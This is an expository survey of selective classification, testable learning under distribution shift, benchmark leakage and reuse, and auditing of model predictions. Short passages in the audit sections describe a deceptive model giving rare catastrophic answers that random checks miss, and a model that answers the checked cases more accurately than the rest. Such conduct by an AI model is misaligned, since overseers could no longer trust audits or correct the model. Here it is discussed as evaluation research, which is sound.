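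Suppose a disease is present exactly when a blood level lies within some unknown range. A hospital has 1,000 past samples, all healthy, and 1,000 new ones to classify. The range contains none of the past levels, so it lies in a gap between two neighbouring past levels (or beyond the lowest or highest). The hospital can abstain on the new samples in any gap that holds more than 70 of them and answer "healthy" for the rest. Its answers are then wrong for at most 70 samples, because the range lies within a single gap.

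At most 14 gaps can hold more than 70 of the 1,000 new samples. Even the 14 widest gaps contain only about 7% of the source distribution on average, so the hospital would rarely abstain on patients like those it had before. The hospital needs both the new unlabelled samples and the option to abstain. Without the samples, it wouldn't know which gaps hold many new patients, and all the new patients could be in a single gap.

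The general algorithm, *Rejectron*, works as follows:

1. Fit a classifier h to the labelled source cases.
2. Look for another rule in the class that agrees with h on all of those cases but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the target inputs, counting only inputs not yet rejected.
3. If there is one, abstain wherever the two disagree, and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

The second rule resembles the critic that Rosenfeld and Garg use to bound a classifier's error. An ordinary training program can find this rule from an artificial dataset that contains many copies of each source case with h's answer and one copy of each remaining target input with the opposite answer. Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the target inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds.

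When the algorithm stops, h makes a wrong prediction, rather than abstaining, on at most a fraction ε of the target inputs. The true rule is in the class and agrees with h on the source cases, so if it disagreed with h on more of the remaining inputs than that, step 2 would have made the algorithm continue.

The algorithm also never rejects a labelled source case. By an argument based on the VC dimension, it therefore rarely rejects new cases from the source distribution. With n labelled source cases, n target inputs and VC dimension d, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of errors and the share of abstentions among ordinary inputs are both at most

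√(2d log₂(2n)/n) + log₂(1/δ)/n.

Here an opponent who knows h and the algorithm may replace any number of n ordinary inputs with anything. The second share is the fraction of the original n inputs that the learner would reject. For d = 2 and n = 10,000, the bound is about 7.6% at 95% confidence. For d = 10 it is 17%, and reducing it to 5% takes about 145,000 cases of each kind.

The bound shrinks like √(d/n), which is slower than the d/n rate of the usual error bound without shift. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this rate is unavoidable for some classes, even with unlimited unlabelled target inputs.

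The learner may have to abstain on every target case, since all of them may be unfamiliar. But its abstention rate on the target is at most its rate on the source plus the total variation distance between the two input distributions. The density ratio gives a more detailed limit. If the learner abstains on 2% of source cases, then the rejected inputs that are at most five times as common in the target as in the source make up at most 10% of the target.

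Abstention can occur without a lack of overlap, and a lack of overlap doesn't always lead to abstention. In the earlier example of odd and even numbers, where each rule labels numbers below a threshold yes, suppose the learner has seen most of the odd numbers and all were labelled no. Any threshold rule that fits them also labels almost every even number no, so Rejectron hardly abstains. Answering no is right because the assumption that the odd and even numbers share a rule excludes the case where all the even numbers are yes.

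The guarantee is much weaker if the best shared rule is wrong on a fraction η of both source and target cases. No method can then keep the combined rate of errors and abstentions below the order of √η, which is 10% when η is 1%.

Goldwasser and colleagues also tried a related algorithm that needs no labels to decide where to abstain. They trained a classifier on lower-case handwritten letters and tested it on a mixture of lower-case and capital letters. In another test, they included many copies of images that the classifier got wrong. The algorithm was highly accurate on the letters it accepted, and mostly rejected the capitals and the repeated images.

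### A version that needs less computation

Step 2 of Rejectron has to find the rule that makes the fewest errors on artificial data, though there may be no rule that fits the data perfectly. This problem, called *agnostic* learning, can take far more computing time than learning from data that some rule fits perfectly. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) replaces it with an easier problem called *reliable* learning. A reliable learner looks for a rule that catches as many of the true cases as possible with almost no false alarms.

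The *Slice-and-Dice* algorithm first divides the inputs by whether the classifier predicts yes or no. In each group, it repeatedly trains a detector that flags target inputs but almost never source inputs, and it abstains on the inputs the detector flags.

Dividing the inputs by predicted answer matters because a single detector may miss the inputs that need rejecting. Suppose the rules are lines through the centre of a circle, and the source has two opposite points on the circle. The target has those two points and another opposite pair, whose answers can't be determined from the source. A line through the centre puts the two points of each pair on opposite sides, so it can't separate one pair from the other. But the points with the same predicted answer include only one from each pair, and a line through the centre can separate those two.

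Kalai and Kanade prove that a class allows efficient learning with abstention under any shift exactly when it allows efficient reliable learning. This appears to be harder than ordinary learning but easier than agnostic learning. For example, *parity* rules, which check whether an odd number of certain features are present, can be learned efficiently with abstention, although nobody knows how to learn them efficiently from noisy labels. Rules of the form "yes if all of these features are present" are easy to learn without shift, but an efficient method for learning them with abstention under any shift would also solve a long-standing open problem in learning theory.

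### Accepting or rejecting the whole batch

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, let the learner refuse the task as a whole. From labelled source cases and unlabelled target inputs, it either outputs a classifier or rejects. With high probability, it must satisfy two conditions:

- *Soundness*: if it outputs a classifier, the target error is at most ε.
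- *Completeness*: if the target inputs have the same distribution as the source inputs, it outputs a classifier.

The first condition assumes that one rule in the class fits both source and target. A selective learner can also do this, by rejecting the batch whenever it would abstain on more than a small share of the target. However, Klivans and colleagues show that faster methods exist for some classes if the source inputs follow a known distribution.

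One such class is decision trees, which predict by applying a series of yes/no tests to an input. Suppose a tree has 16 possible end points, and all combinations of features are equally common in the source. One source input in 4,096 follows any particular sequence of twelve results, so if we cut every branch after twelve tests, at most 16 in 4,096 source inputs, or 0.4%, would have continued past a cut. A learner may never find out what the tree predicts for these inputs. This adds little error on the source, but the target could consist entirely of such inputs.

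The learner can detect this by comparing the average products of features, known as *moments*, in the source and target. If each feature xᵢ is +1 for yes and −1 for no, the share of inputs that reach a given cut is the average of a product of twelve factors, each either (1 + xᵢ)/2 or (1 − xᵢ)/2. Multiplying out the factors gives a weighted sum of products of up to twelve features. If each of these products has the same average in the target as in the source, the cut is equally rare in both.

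The *moment-matching* test compares the averages of all products of up to 24 features. If any differ noticeably, the learner rejects. Otherwise it fits a degree-12 polynomial p to the source labels, also coded as +1 and −1, and predicts the sign of p.

To see why this is safe, let f be the true tree. Let p↑ be the tree with every cut branch answering yes, and p↓ the tree with every cut branch answering no. Both are polynomials of degree at most twelve, and f always lies between them, so

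(p − f)² ≤ 2(p − p↓)² + 2(p↑ − p↓)².

The right-hand side is a polynomial of degree at most 24, so the test ensures its average is about the same in the target as in the source. When the sign is wrong, (p − f)² is at least 1, so the target error is at most this average. In the example, the bound is about 16%, ignoring sampling error, and later cuts make it smaller.

With 100 features, however, there are more than 10²² products of up to 24 features, so nobody could run this test in practice. The theorems describe how running time grows, and some of the rates are much better than others. For m features, Klivans and colleagues give these:

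| Rules | Source inputs | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Half-spaces with a boundary through the origin | Log-concave, such as a normal distribution | Polynomial in m and 1/ε |
| Any half-spaces, one fits perfectly | Normal | m^O(log(1/ε)) |
| Any half-spaces, none fits perfectly | Normal | m^Õ(1/ε²) |
| Decision trees of size s | All combinations equally common | m^O(log(s/ε)) |
| Monotone rules | All combinations equally common | At least 2^Ω(m) |

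A *half-space* is a classifier that outputs yes on one side of a flat boundary and no on the other. If the boundary passes through the origin, the learner can estimate its direction accurately and then check that few target inputs are close enough to it for their labels to be in doubt. If the boundary is far from the origin, nearly all source labels are the same and its direction may be impossible to estimate, so the learner instead uses moments to check that few target inputs are likely to lie beyond it.

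A rule is *monotone* if adding a feature never changes its answer from yes to no. Learning such rules without shift takes time of about 2^√m for a fixed error, so certifying the target error is much harder. The same is true of rules that answer yes inside a convex region.

The joint error is the lowest combined source and target error that any single rule achieves. If no rule fits perfectly, an accepted classifier's target error is at most a constant times the joint error, plus ε. Klivans and colleagues prove that some dependence on the joint error is unavoidable.

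### Multiaccuracy as a benchmark

The usual form of this guarantee is the joint error plus the lowest source error in the class plus ε. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, points out a weakness in this form. If there is no shift and the best rule is wrong 10% of the time, the joint error is 20% and the guarantee is 30% + ε, whereas an ordinary agnostic learner would guarantee 10% + ε.

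He proposes a different target for the learner, the *shift multiaccuracy error*. For each rule f in the class, take the share of target inputs on which the classifier h disagrees with f, and subtract f's source error. The shift multiaccuracy error is the largest of these differences, and it doesn't involve any target outcomes. If f\* is the rule that attains the joint error, then

target error of h ≤ (share of target on which h and f\* disagree) + (target error of f\*)
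≤ shift multiaccuracy error + (source error of f\*) + (target error of f\*).

The last two terms add up to the joint error. A learner that keeps the first term below ε therefore has a target error of at most the joint error plus ε, or 20% + ε in the example.

Suppose the class has only two rules, "always yes" and "always no", and 70% of source cases are yes. The rule "always yes" disagrees with "always no" on the whole target, while "always no" has a source error of 70%, so the shift multiaccuracy error of "always yes" is 30%. A classifier that answers yes at random 70% of the time disagrees with each rule as often as that rule is wrong on the source, so its shift multiaccuracy error is zero. If every target outcome is no, "always yes" is wrong every time and the random classifier is wrong 70% of the time. But if there is no shift, "always yes" is wrong 30% of the time and the random classifier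 42%. Hedging against the worst labels the target could have lowers the shift multiaccuracy error, but it leads to more mistakes when the shift is harmless.

Stavropoulos shows that the known running times for classes with suitable polynomials still hold under the new benchmark, and that achieving the benchmark is at least as hard as agnostic learning. For half-spaces with normal source inputs, this hardness result implies a lower bound of m^Ω(1/ε), while the best known method takes m^Õ(1/ε²). The bound applies to algorithms that use the data only through approximate averages, including gradient descent and moment matching. The only lower bound known before was about m^log(1/ε).

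He also finds that the *Rademacher complexity* of the class determines the number of cases needed, up to polynomial factors. This complexity measures how well the class's rules can match random labels on a sample of inputs. The number of cases can be much larger than agnostic learning requires, because the learner also has to rule out harmful shifts.

### What the methods have to assume

| Task | Labels it uses | What must stay fixed | Effect of a large shift |
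|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit | Random sample of the target | Nothing | The estimate is as precise as before |
| Transductive online learning | Target outcomes, one at a time | One rule in the class fits the whole list | None on the mistake bound |
| Selective classification | Source only | One rule in the class fits source and target | The learner may abstain on most inputs |
| Testable learning | Source only | The same, at least approximately | The learner may reject the batch |

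The assumption of a shared rule is reasonable for some tasks. Goldwasser and colleagues mention illegal images, whose legality under US law depends only on the image itself, so the correct label stays the same unless the law changes. The assumption fails when a new central bank governor reacts differently to the same news. Next year's questions may then look just like past ones, so a selective learner would rarely abstain and a testable learner would accept, but many of the answers would be wrong. In the agnostic version, the guarantee still holds because the joint error is large, but the firm can't tell that the error is large without target outcomes.

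If an online learner uses the halving strategy with 10,000 known prices, a fourteenth mistake proves that no single threshold fits all the outcomes.

### What rejection costs the user

The error guarantee for selective classification counts mistakes as a share of all target inputs, including those on which the learner abstains. With a 5% limit, the learner could give up to 500 wrong answers to the firm's 10,000 questions, which would be a quarter of its answers if it answered only 2,000. Conformal selection instead limits the expected share of mistakes among accepted answers, but it relies on exchangeability.

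Someone also has to deal with the rejected cases, which may be the ones where help is most needed. A system trained on lung scans from before 2019 might abstain on many scans of patients with COVID-19, leaving radiologists to read them during an epidemic. Goldwasser and colleagues note that the rejections can still be useful, since a cluster of unusual scans could reveal a new disease.

Rejections can also affect some groups of people more than others. Goldwasser and colleagues cite commercial systems that were highly inaccurate at classifying the gender of people with darker skin, probably because the training images mostly showed people with lighter skin. A selective version might refuse to classify many of the same people. In such cases, Goldwasser and colleagues recommend collecting more varied training data or not using machine learning at all.

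Rejecting a whole batch leaves the user with no predictions. The definition of testable learning guarantees acceptance only when the two input distributions are identical, and next year's questions will never have exactly the same mix as past ones. Some tests are more tolerant, such as the one for half-spaces through the origin, which can accept any suitably scaled log-concave target. A rejection means only that the learner could not certify the classifier, which might still be accurate. A random audit would measure its accuracy, but the firm can't always obtain target outcomes, for example when the target cases are private messages that nobody is allowed to read.

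## When checking a fixed set misleads

A random audit measures the average loss on a fixed set if the predictions were complete before anyone chose which ones to check. People often want to conclude more from an audit, or have to work with one that isn't random.

### Test items the model has already seen

If a model has memorised the answers to a public benchmark, its average loss on that benchmark is low, and a random audit would confirm this. But the low loss is no longer evidence of how the model would do on new questions, which is usually what people want to know.

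Talwar studies what an evaluator can still find out in this situation, using a game between a learner, Lauren, and an evaluator, Evelyn:

1. Both receive the same n labelled cases, which are random draws from the distribution of interest.
2. Lauren uses these cases, and anything else she knows, to build a predictor.
3. Evelyn sees the predictor's answers on the n cases and estimates its risk.

Evelyn's method has to work for every predictor that Lauren might build. Suppose Lauren chooses between two predictors that both answer every input in the sample correctly. One also answers all other inputs correctly, and the other answers them all wrongly. Evelyn sees n correct answers either way, so her estimate is the same for both. If a fresh input has probability u of not being in the sample, the two risks differ by u, and her estimate is off by at least u/2 for one of them. Even knowing the correct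 answer for every input wouldn't help her, because she can't see the predictor's answers outside the sample.

Next year's questions rarely match old ones word for word, so u is close to 1 for the firm. This kind of evaluation works only if u is small, which requires a limited number of inputs to account for nearly all cases. Talwar calls such distributions *amenable* and gives word frequencies as an example. In one collection of Reddit posts, 1,000 words make up nearly three quarters of the text, and 100,000 make up nearly 99%. A developer can therefore test a text-to-speech model on common words even if its training data included them. Users of a transit agency's chatbot will often ask the price of a monthly pass, so Talwar argues that a test should include this question even if it appears many times in the training data.

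When k inputs account for nearly all cases, Evelyn can estimate the risk by counting as a mistake every input whose answer she hasn't seen. To get within α of the true risk, she needs on the order of k/α² labelled cases, compared with 1/α² for a fresh sample. With k = 1,000, yes/no outcomes and zero–one loss, Talwar's formula gives about 5.7 million cases for an error of 0.05 at 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality gives 738 for a fresh sample.

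The constants in the proof account for part of this difference, but Talwar shows that growth in proportion to k is unavoidable in the worst case, because Lauren may know the true frequencies of the inputs better than Evelyn does. Suppose 1,000 inputs are equally common and the sample has 10,000 cases, so each input appears about ten times. Lauren builds a predictor that is right on the 500 inputs that appeared most often and wrong on the rest. Its error rate is about 37.5% on the sample, but its true error rate is 50%. Evelyn could correct for this if she knew that the inputs were equally common, but she has only their counts in the sample.

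### Extra queries and self-correction

Talwar also considers an evaluator, Evelyn, who can draw fresh unlabelled inputs and run the predictor on them. Suppose she knows that the correct answers follow some rule in a given class. She might accept any predictor that fits the labelled cases and matches some rule in the class on fresh inputs. This test fails because Lauren could memorise the labelled answers and follow a wrong rule from the class everywhere else.

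A *self-corrector*, an idea from research on program testing, solves this problem for some classes. One such class is the parity rules, which output yes if an odd number of certain features are present. Suppose that all combinations of features are equally common, and Evelyn wants to find out which parity rule g the predictor mostly follows. For an input x, she picks a random input r and forms x′ by switching the features of x that are present in r. She then asks the predictor about r and x′ instead of x, because for any parity rule, g(x) is yes exactly when g(r) and g(x′) differ.

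Each of r and x′ is equally likely to be any input. So if the predictor departs from g on 10% of inputs, its answers to r and x′ give g(x) at least 80% of the time, and a majority vote over many choices of r almost always gives g(x). Evelyn can then compare g with the true labels on the old cases, and compare the predictor with g on fresh unlabelled inputs. Apart from sampling error, the predictor's error rate is at most the sum of these two disagreement rates. If Lauren followed a wrong parity rule outside the sample, g will be wrong on about half of the labelled cases, because any two different parity rules disagree on half of all inputs.

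The labelled cases can be the same ones Lauren used, but there must be enough of them to determine the correct rule. If several rules fit them, Lauren could pick one at random, and no number of unlabelled inputs would show whether she picked the right one. Determining a parity rule on d features takes on the order of d labels, and in general the number of labels needed is usually at least about the VC dimension.

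Evaluation may therefore save few or no labels compared with learning, but it can save computing time. Nobody knows how to learn parity rules efficiently from noisy labels, but Talwar shows that evaluation is still fast. The method requires a known class with a self-corrector, which nobody has for forecasting questions. Talwar sees some resemblance between this method and shuffling the options in multiple-choice tests, which catches a model that has memorised only the letter of the right answer.

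### Leaked benchmarks for language models

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports direct evidence of leaks in *base models*, language models not yet trained to follow instructions. The researchers gave four such models a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. Some reproduced other questions from the same test word for word, with the correct answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark, compared with 9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base.

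The researchers then recalculated each model's scores, counting every reproduced item as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first place to last among the four models. DeepSeek's fell only from 78.0% to 76.5%. The last column below follows from the other figures for ERNIE:

| Benchmark | Items reproduced | Original score | Score with those items counted as wrong | Correct among the other items |
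|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3% | 100% | 3.7% | 100% |
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | 97% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | 86% |

In the adjusted score, every item ERNIE reproduced counts as a failure, much as Evelyn counts unseen inputs as mistakes. On the items it didn't reproduce, ERNIE did nearly as well as before. It may be good at such questions, or it may have seen these items too without reproducing them. We can't tell from either score how well it would do on new questions.

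New versions of the test items are more informative. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also repeats an experiment with 89 programming tasks whose requirements or starting code had been slightly changed. The success rate fell from 75.8% to 62.5% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and from 83.8% to 68.0% for Kimi-K3.1-Pro. The changed tasks could be harder, which would explain part of each drop. Testing a model older than the original tasks would help measure that part.

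### Reusing one test to choose models

A test can also lose its value without any leak. If developers use each score to decide what to try next, their models gradually fit chance features of the test sample.

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) used random data to show that a test set can mislead when it is also used to choose features. Each case had 10,000 random features and a random yes/no outcome, so no classifier could do better than guessing on new cases. A simulated analyst had a training set and a separate test set, each with 10,000 cases, and kept the features that correlated with the outcome in the same direction in both. The analyst then predicted the outcome by a vote of the 500 features with the strongest correlations. These predictions were right for over 63% of the test cases, but only about 50% of new ones.

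If labels are too scarce for a second, unused sample, the firm can get more use out of one sample by revealing less about it. *Thresholdout*, the method of Dwork and colleagues, handles each query as follows:

1. Calculate the candidate's average loss on the training set and on the test set.
2. If the two are close, return only the training figure.
3. Otherwise return the test figure with some random noise added, and deduct one from a budget.

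Step 2 reveals almost nothing about the test set, so developers can ask about very many candidates. The number of test cases needed grows with the logarithm of the number of queries and at most in proportion to the budget. But the constants are large, and for 1,000 queries, a budget of ten and an error of 0.05, the theorem requires about 69 million test cases. Dwork and colleagues used much less cautious settings in their simulation, and the method still prevented the false improvement.

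*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) uses a simpler method with smaller constants. Developers find out only whether each new model beats the best one so far, an idea adapted from Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt's *Ladder* (2015). Suppose developers submit up to 50 models and the seventh improvement is the last. The first model always counts as an improvement, so there are about 14 million ways to place the other six among the remaining 49 submissions. The model that made the seventh improvement depends on the test only through this pattern, so the union bound has to cover only 14 million possible models. With 5,000 test cases the half-width is 4.7 percentage points, and with 400 it would be about 17.

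In practice, benchmark reuse has often done less harm than these worst cases suggest. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues followed the original procedures to build new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two heavily used image benchmarks. Accuracy was 3% to 15% lower on the new CIFAR-10 test and 11% to 14% lower on the new ImageNet test. But each point gained on an old test corresponded to more than a point on the new one, whereas tuning to the old tests should have made recent gains smaller on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder.

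Bertran and colleagues suggest that reusing a validation set does little harm because successful strategies can be described briefly. They had an AI agent search for a good model using validation scores, then gave a fresh agent the training data and a summary of the strategy in at most 32 *tokens*, or short pieces of text. The second agent largely matched the first one's results. So few tokens can't carry much information about the validation set, although the formal bound on overfitting is loose, at about 20 percentage points for 5,000 cases and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. When agents were given the validation data and told to maximise the score by any means, they overfitted, and a fresh agent with a short summary could not reproduce their gains.

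Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on five datasets to measure the effect of a common form of test-set reuse in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. In each run, they tried 30 random settings for a type of model, such as different learning rates, and compared picking the best on the test set with picking it on a separate validation set. Using the test set raised the test score, but usually by less than the score varied between runs. On CIFAR-10, both methods picked the same settings about half the time. Rankings of models hardly changed when all were tuned the same way. This is a mild form of reuse, because the 30 settings didn't depend on earlier scores.

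Benchmarks that report several scores may be easier to overfit. Developers who respond only to new records learn little from other submissions when there is a single ranking, but with several tasks, many more submissions can be the best for some weighting of the tasks. For example, if three models have losses of (0.1, 0.9), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1) on two tasks, each is the best of the three for some weighting, so each result may influence what developers try next.

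Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, prove that this can greatly increase the number of test cases needed. With k submissions and a fixed number of tasks, the number of test cases needed in the worst case grows like ln k. If the number of tasks also grows like ln k, the worst case can grow like √k. For a million submissions, ln k is about 14 and √k is 1,000.

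Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks by submitting thousands of random *routers*, which choose one of two models to answer each question, and combining the routers according to the feedback. In 95% of trials with feedback on separate tasks, the combined router ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out questions. This happened in 49% of trials when the feedback was a single score. These were deliberate attacks with up to 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes the same problem.

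### Rare failures

Suppose an audit of 400 forecasts, drawn at random from a set of 10,000, finds no serious mistakes. If a share p of the set is seriously wrong, the chance that the audit misses all the mistakes is about (1 − p)⁴⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.75%, so at 95% confidence the set could still contain about 75 serious mistakes, or 73 after allowing for sampling without replacement. In general, finding no failures among n random cases gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate.

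Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 labels if the set is very large. To be 95% sure that a set of 10,000 contains no failures, the firm has to label 9,500 of them, because a single failure would have a 5% chance of being among the other 500.

Kokotajlo raised this kind of failure as an objection to Christiano's scheme. He imagined training a model on N human answers and then using it to answer 10N more questions from the same pool. Nothing distinguishes the training questions from the rest for the model, but it could give a catastrophic answer with probability 1/(10N) on each question. It would then have about a 90% chance of giving none in N answers, and about a 63% chance of giving at least one in the next 10N.

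Christiano answered that rare failures need a separate remedy. One candidate is *adversarial training*, in which developers search for inputs that make the model fail and train it on them. He argued that his scheme was still a necessary first step, because such a search doesn't help people who can't tell good answers from bad ones. Another commenter agreed with Kokotajlo that a deceptive model could still fail some of the time, although random samples help a lot.

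Including the harm in the loss doesn't avoid the problem. If one catastrophic answer is as bad as 10,000 ordinary mistakes, the loss has a range of 10,000. With 400 labels, Hoeffding's bound on the error in the estimated average loss is then about 680 ordinary mistakes per answer.

Researchers can estimate much lower failure rates when a program can recognise a failure from the model's output. In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton studied outputs of small language models that were too rare to find by random sampling. One method searched for inputs that produce the rare output and corrected for the search with importance weights. Another extrapolated from the model's internal scores on ordinary inputs. Both gave better estimates than random sampling, and the search gave the best. In 2025, Erik Jones and colleagues measured how likely each test query was to produce a harmful answer, and used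 the largest of these probabilities to forecast failures among up to 1,000 times as many queries. These estimates are wrong if the search misses a kind of failure or the extrapolated pattern does not hold, whereas the limit of 3/n requires only a random sample and correct labels.

The firm can recognise a bad forecast only after it knows the outcome, but it can still choose to label more of the suspicious cases. Suppose a judge flags 500 of the 10,000 forecasts, and 70 of the 75 serious mistakes are among them. A random audit of 400 forecasts would find three serious mistakes on average, while an audit of 200 flagged and 200 unflagged forecasts would find about 28. But even if none of the 200 unflagged forecasts is seriously wrong, the 9,500 unflagged forecasts could still contain about 140 serious mistakes. Labelling more of the suspicious cases therefore finds more mistakes but can weaken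 the guarantee that few remain.

### Selection that is not random

If staff choose what to check for themselves, even a slight preference can matter. Let r be the correlation, across the whole set, between a forecast's loss and whether staff check it. If they check a share f of the set and the losses have standard deviation σ, the average loss in their sample differs from L by exactly

r · σ · √((1 − f)/f).

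The formula follows from writing the covariance between selection and loss as f times this difference. For a set of 10,000, random selection typically gives an r of about 0.01 in either direction, so with 400 checks and σ = 0.23 the error is typically about 0.011. If staff prefer questions that are easy to settle and r is −0.05, they will underestimate the loss by 0.056, five times as much. In a set of a million, an r of −0.005 would cause about the same underestimate with 400 checks.

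A model that can predict which answers people will check can deliberately make those answers more accurate than the rest, and more checks of the same kind would not reveal the difference. So the answers to check have to be drawn at random after the predictions are complete.

### Labellers who make mistakes

In the earlier example, a labeller's independent mistakes on 5% of questions raised the measured error rate from 10% to 14%. A firm that knows the labeller's error rate can correct for it by calculating (0.14 − 0.05)/(1 − 2 × 0.05) = 0.10. This correction fails if the labeller and the model tend to make the same mistakes.

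Labelling errors have a larger effect when failures are rare. If a model is wrong once in 1,000 questions and the labeller once in 100, the measured error rate is about 1.1%, and only about 9% of the apparent failures are real. A labeller who accepts half of all wrong answers hides real failures, so finding no mistakes in 400 answers is consistent with an error rate of up to 1.5% instead of 0.75%. If the labeller always accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, the labels can't set an upper limit on how common it is, however many are collected.

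A firm with a slower but more reliable way to establish the truth can use it on a random part of the audit sample. It can then treat the ordinary labeller as a judge and apply the correction from prediction-powered inference. This works even if the labeller and the model make the same mistakes, provided the slower method is right.

### Predictions that change the outcomes

Some predictions affect the outcomes they predict. Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this *performative prediction* in 2020. An audit still measures the average loss correctly, but a different model might have led to different outcomes.

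Suppose a hospital's model gives each patient in a group an 80% chance of developing a dangerous infection. Without treatment, 80% of them would develop it. Doctors treat everyone with a forecast above 50%, so only 30% become infected. The model's average Brier loss for these patients is 0.46, and a rival model that forecasts 30% for each of them would score 0.21 on the same outcomes. But if the hospital had used the rival model, the doctors would not have treated these patients, 80% would have developed the infection, and the rival's loss would have been 0.41.

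The hospital could learn more by randomly choosing which model's forecast the doctors see for each patient, and assessing each model on its own patients. The rival would still have the lower loss (0.41 versus 0.46), but 80% of its patients would develop the infection, compared with 30% of the other model's patients. The hospital therefore has to compare the patients' health as well as the forecasts' accuracy.

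Randomising in this way requires that one patient's forecast doesn't affect another patient's outcome. If the firm publishes a forecast that a bank will fail, all the bank's customers can react to it. The bank has only one outcome, and no choice of which forecasts to check would show what would have happened without the forecast.
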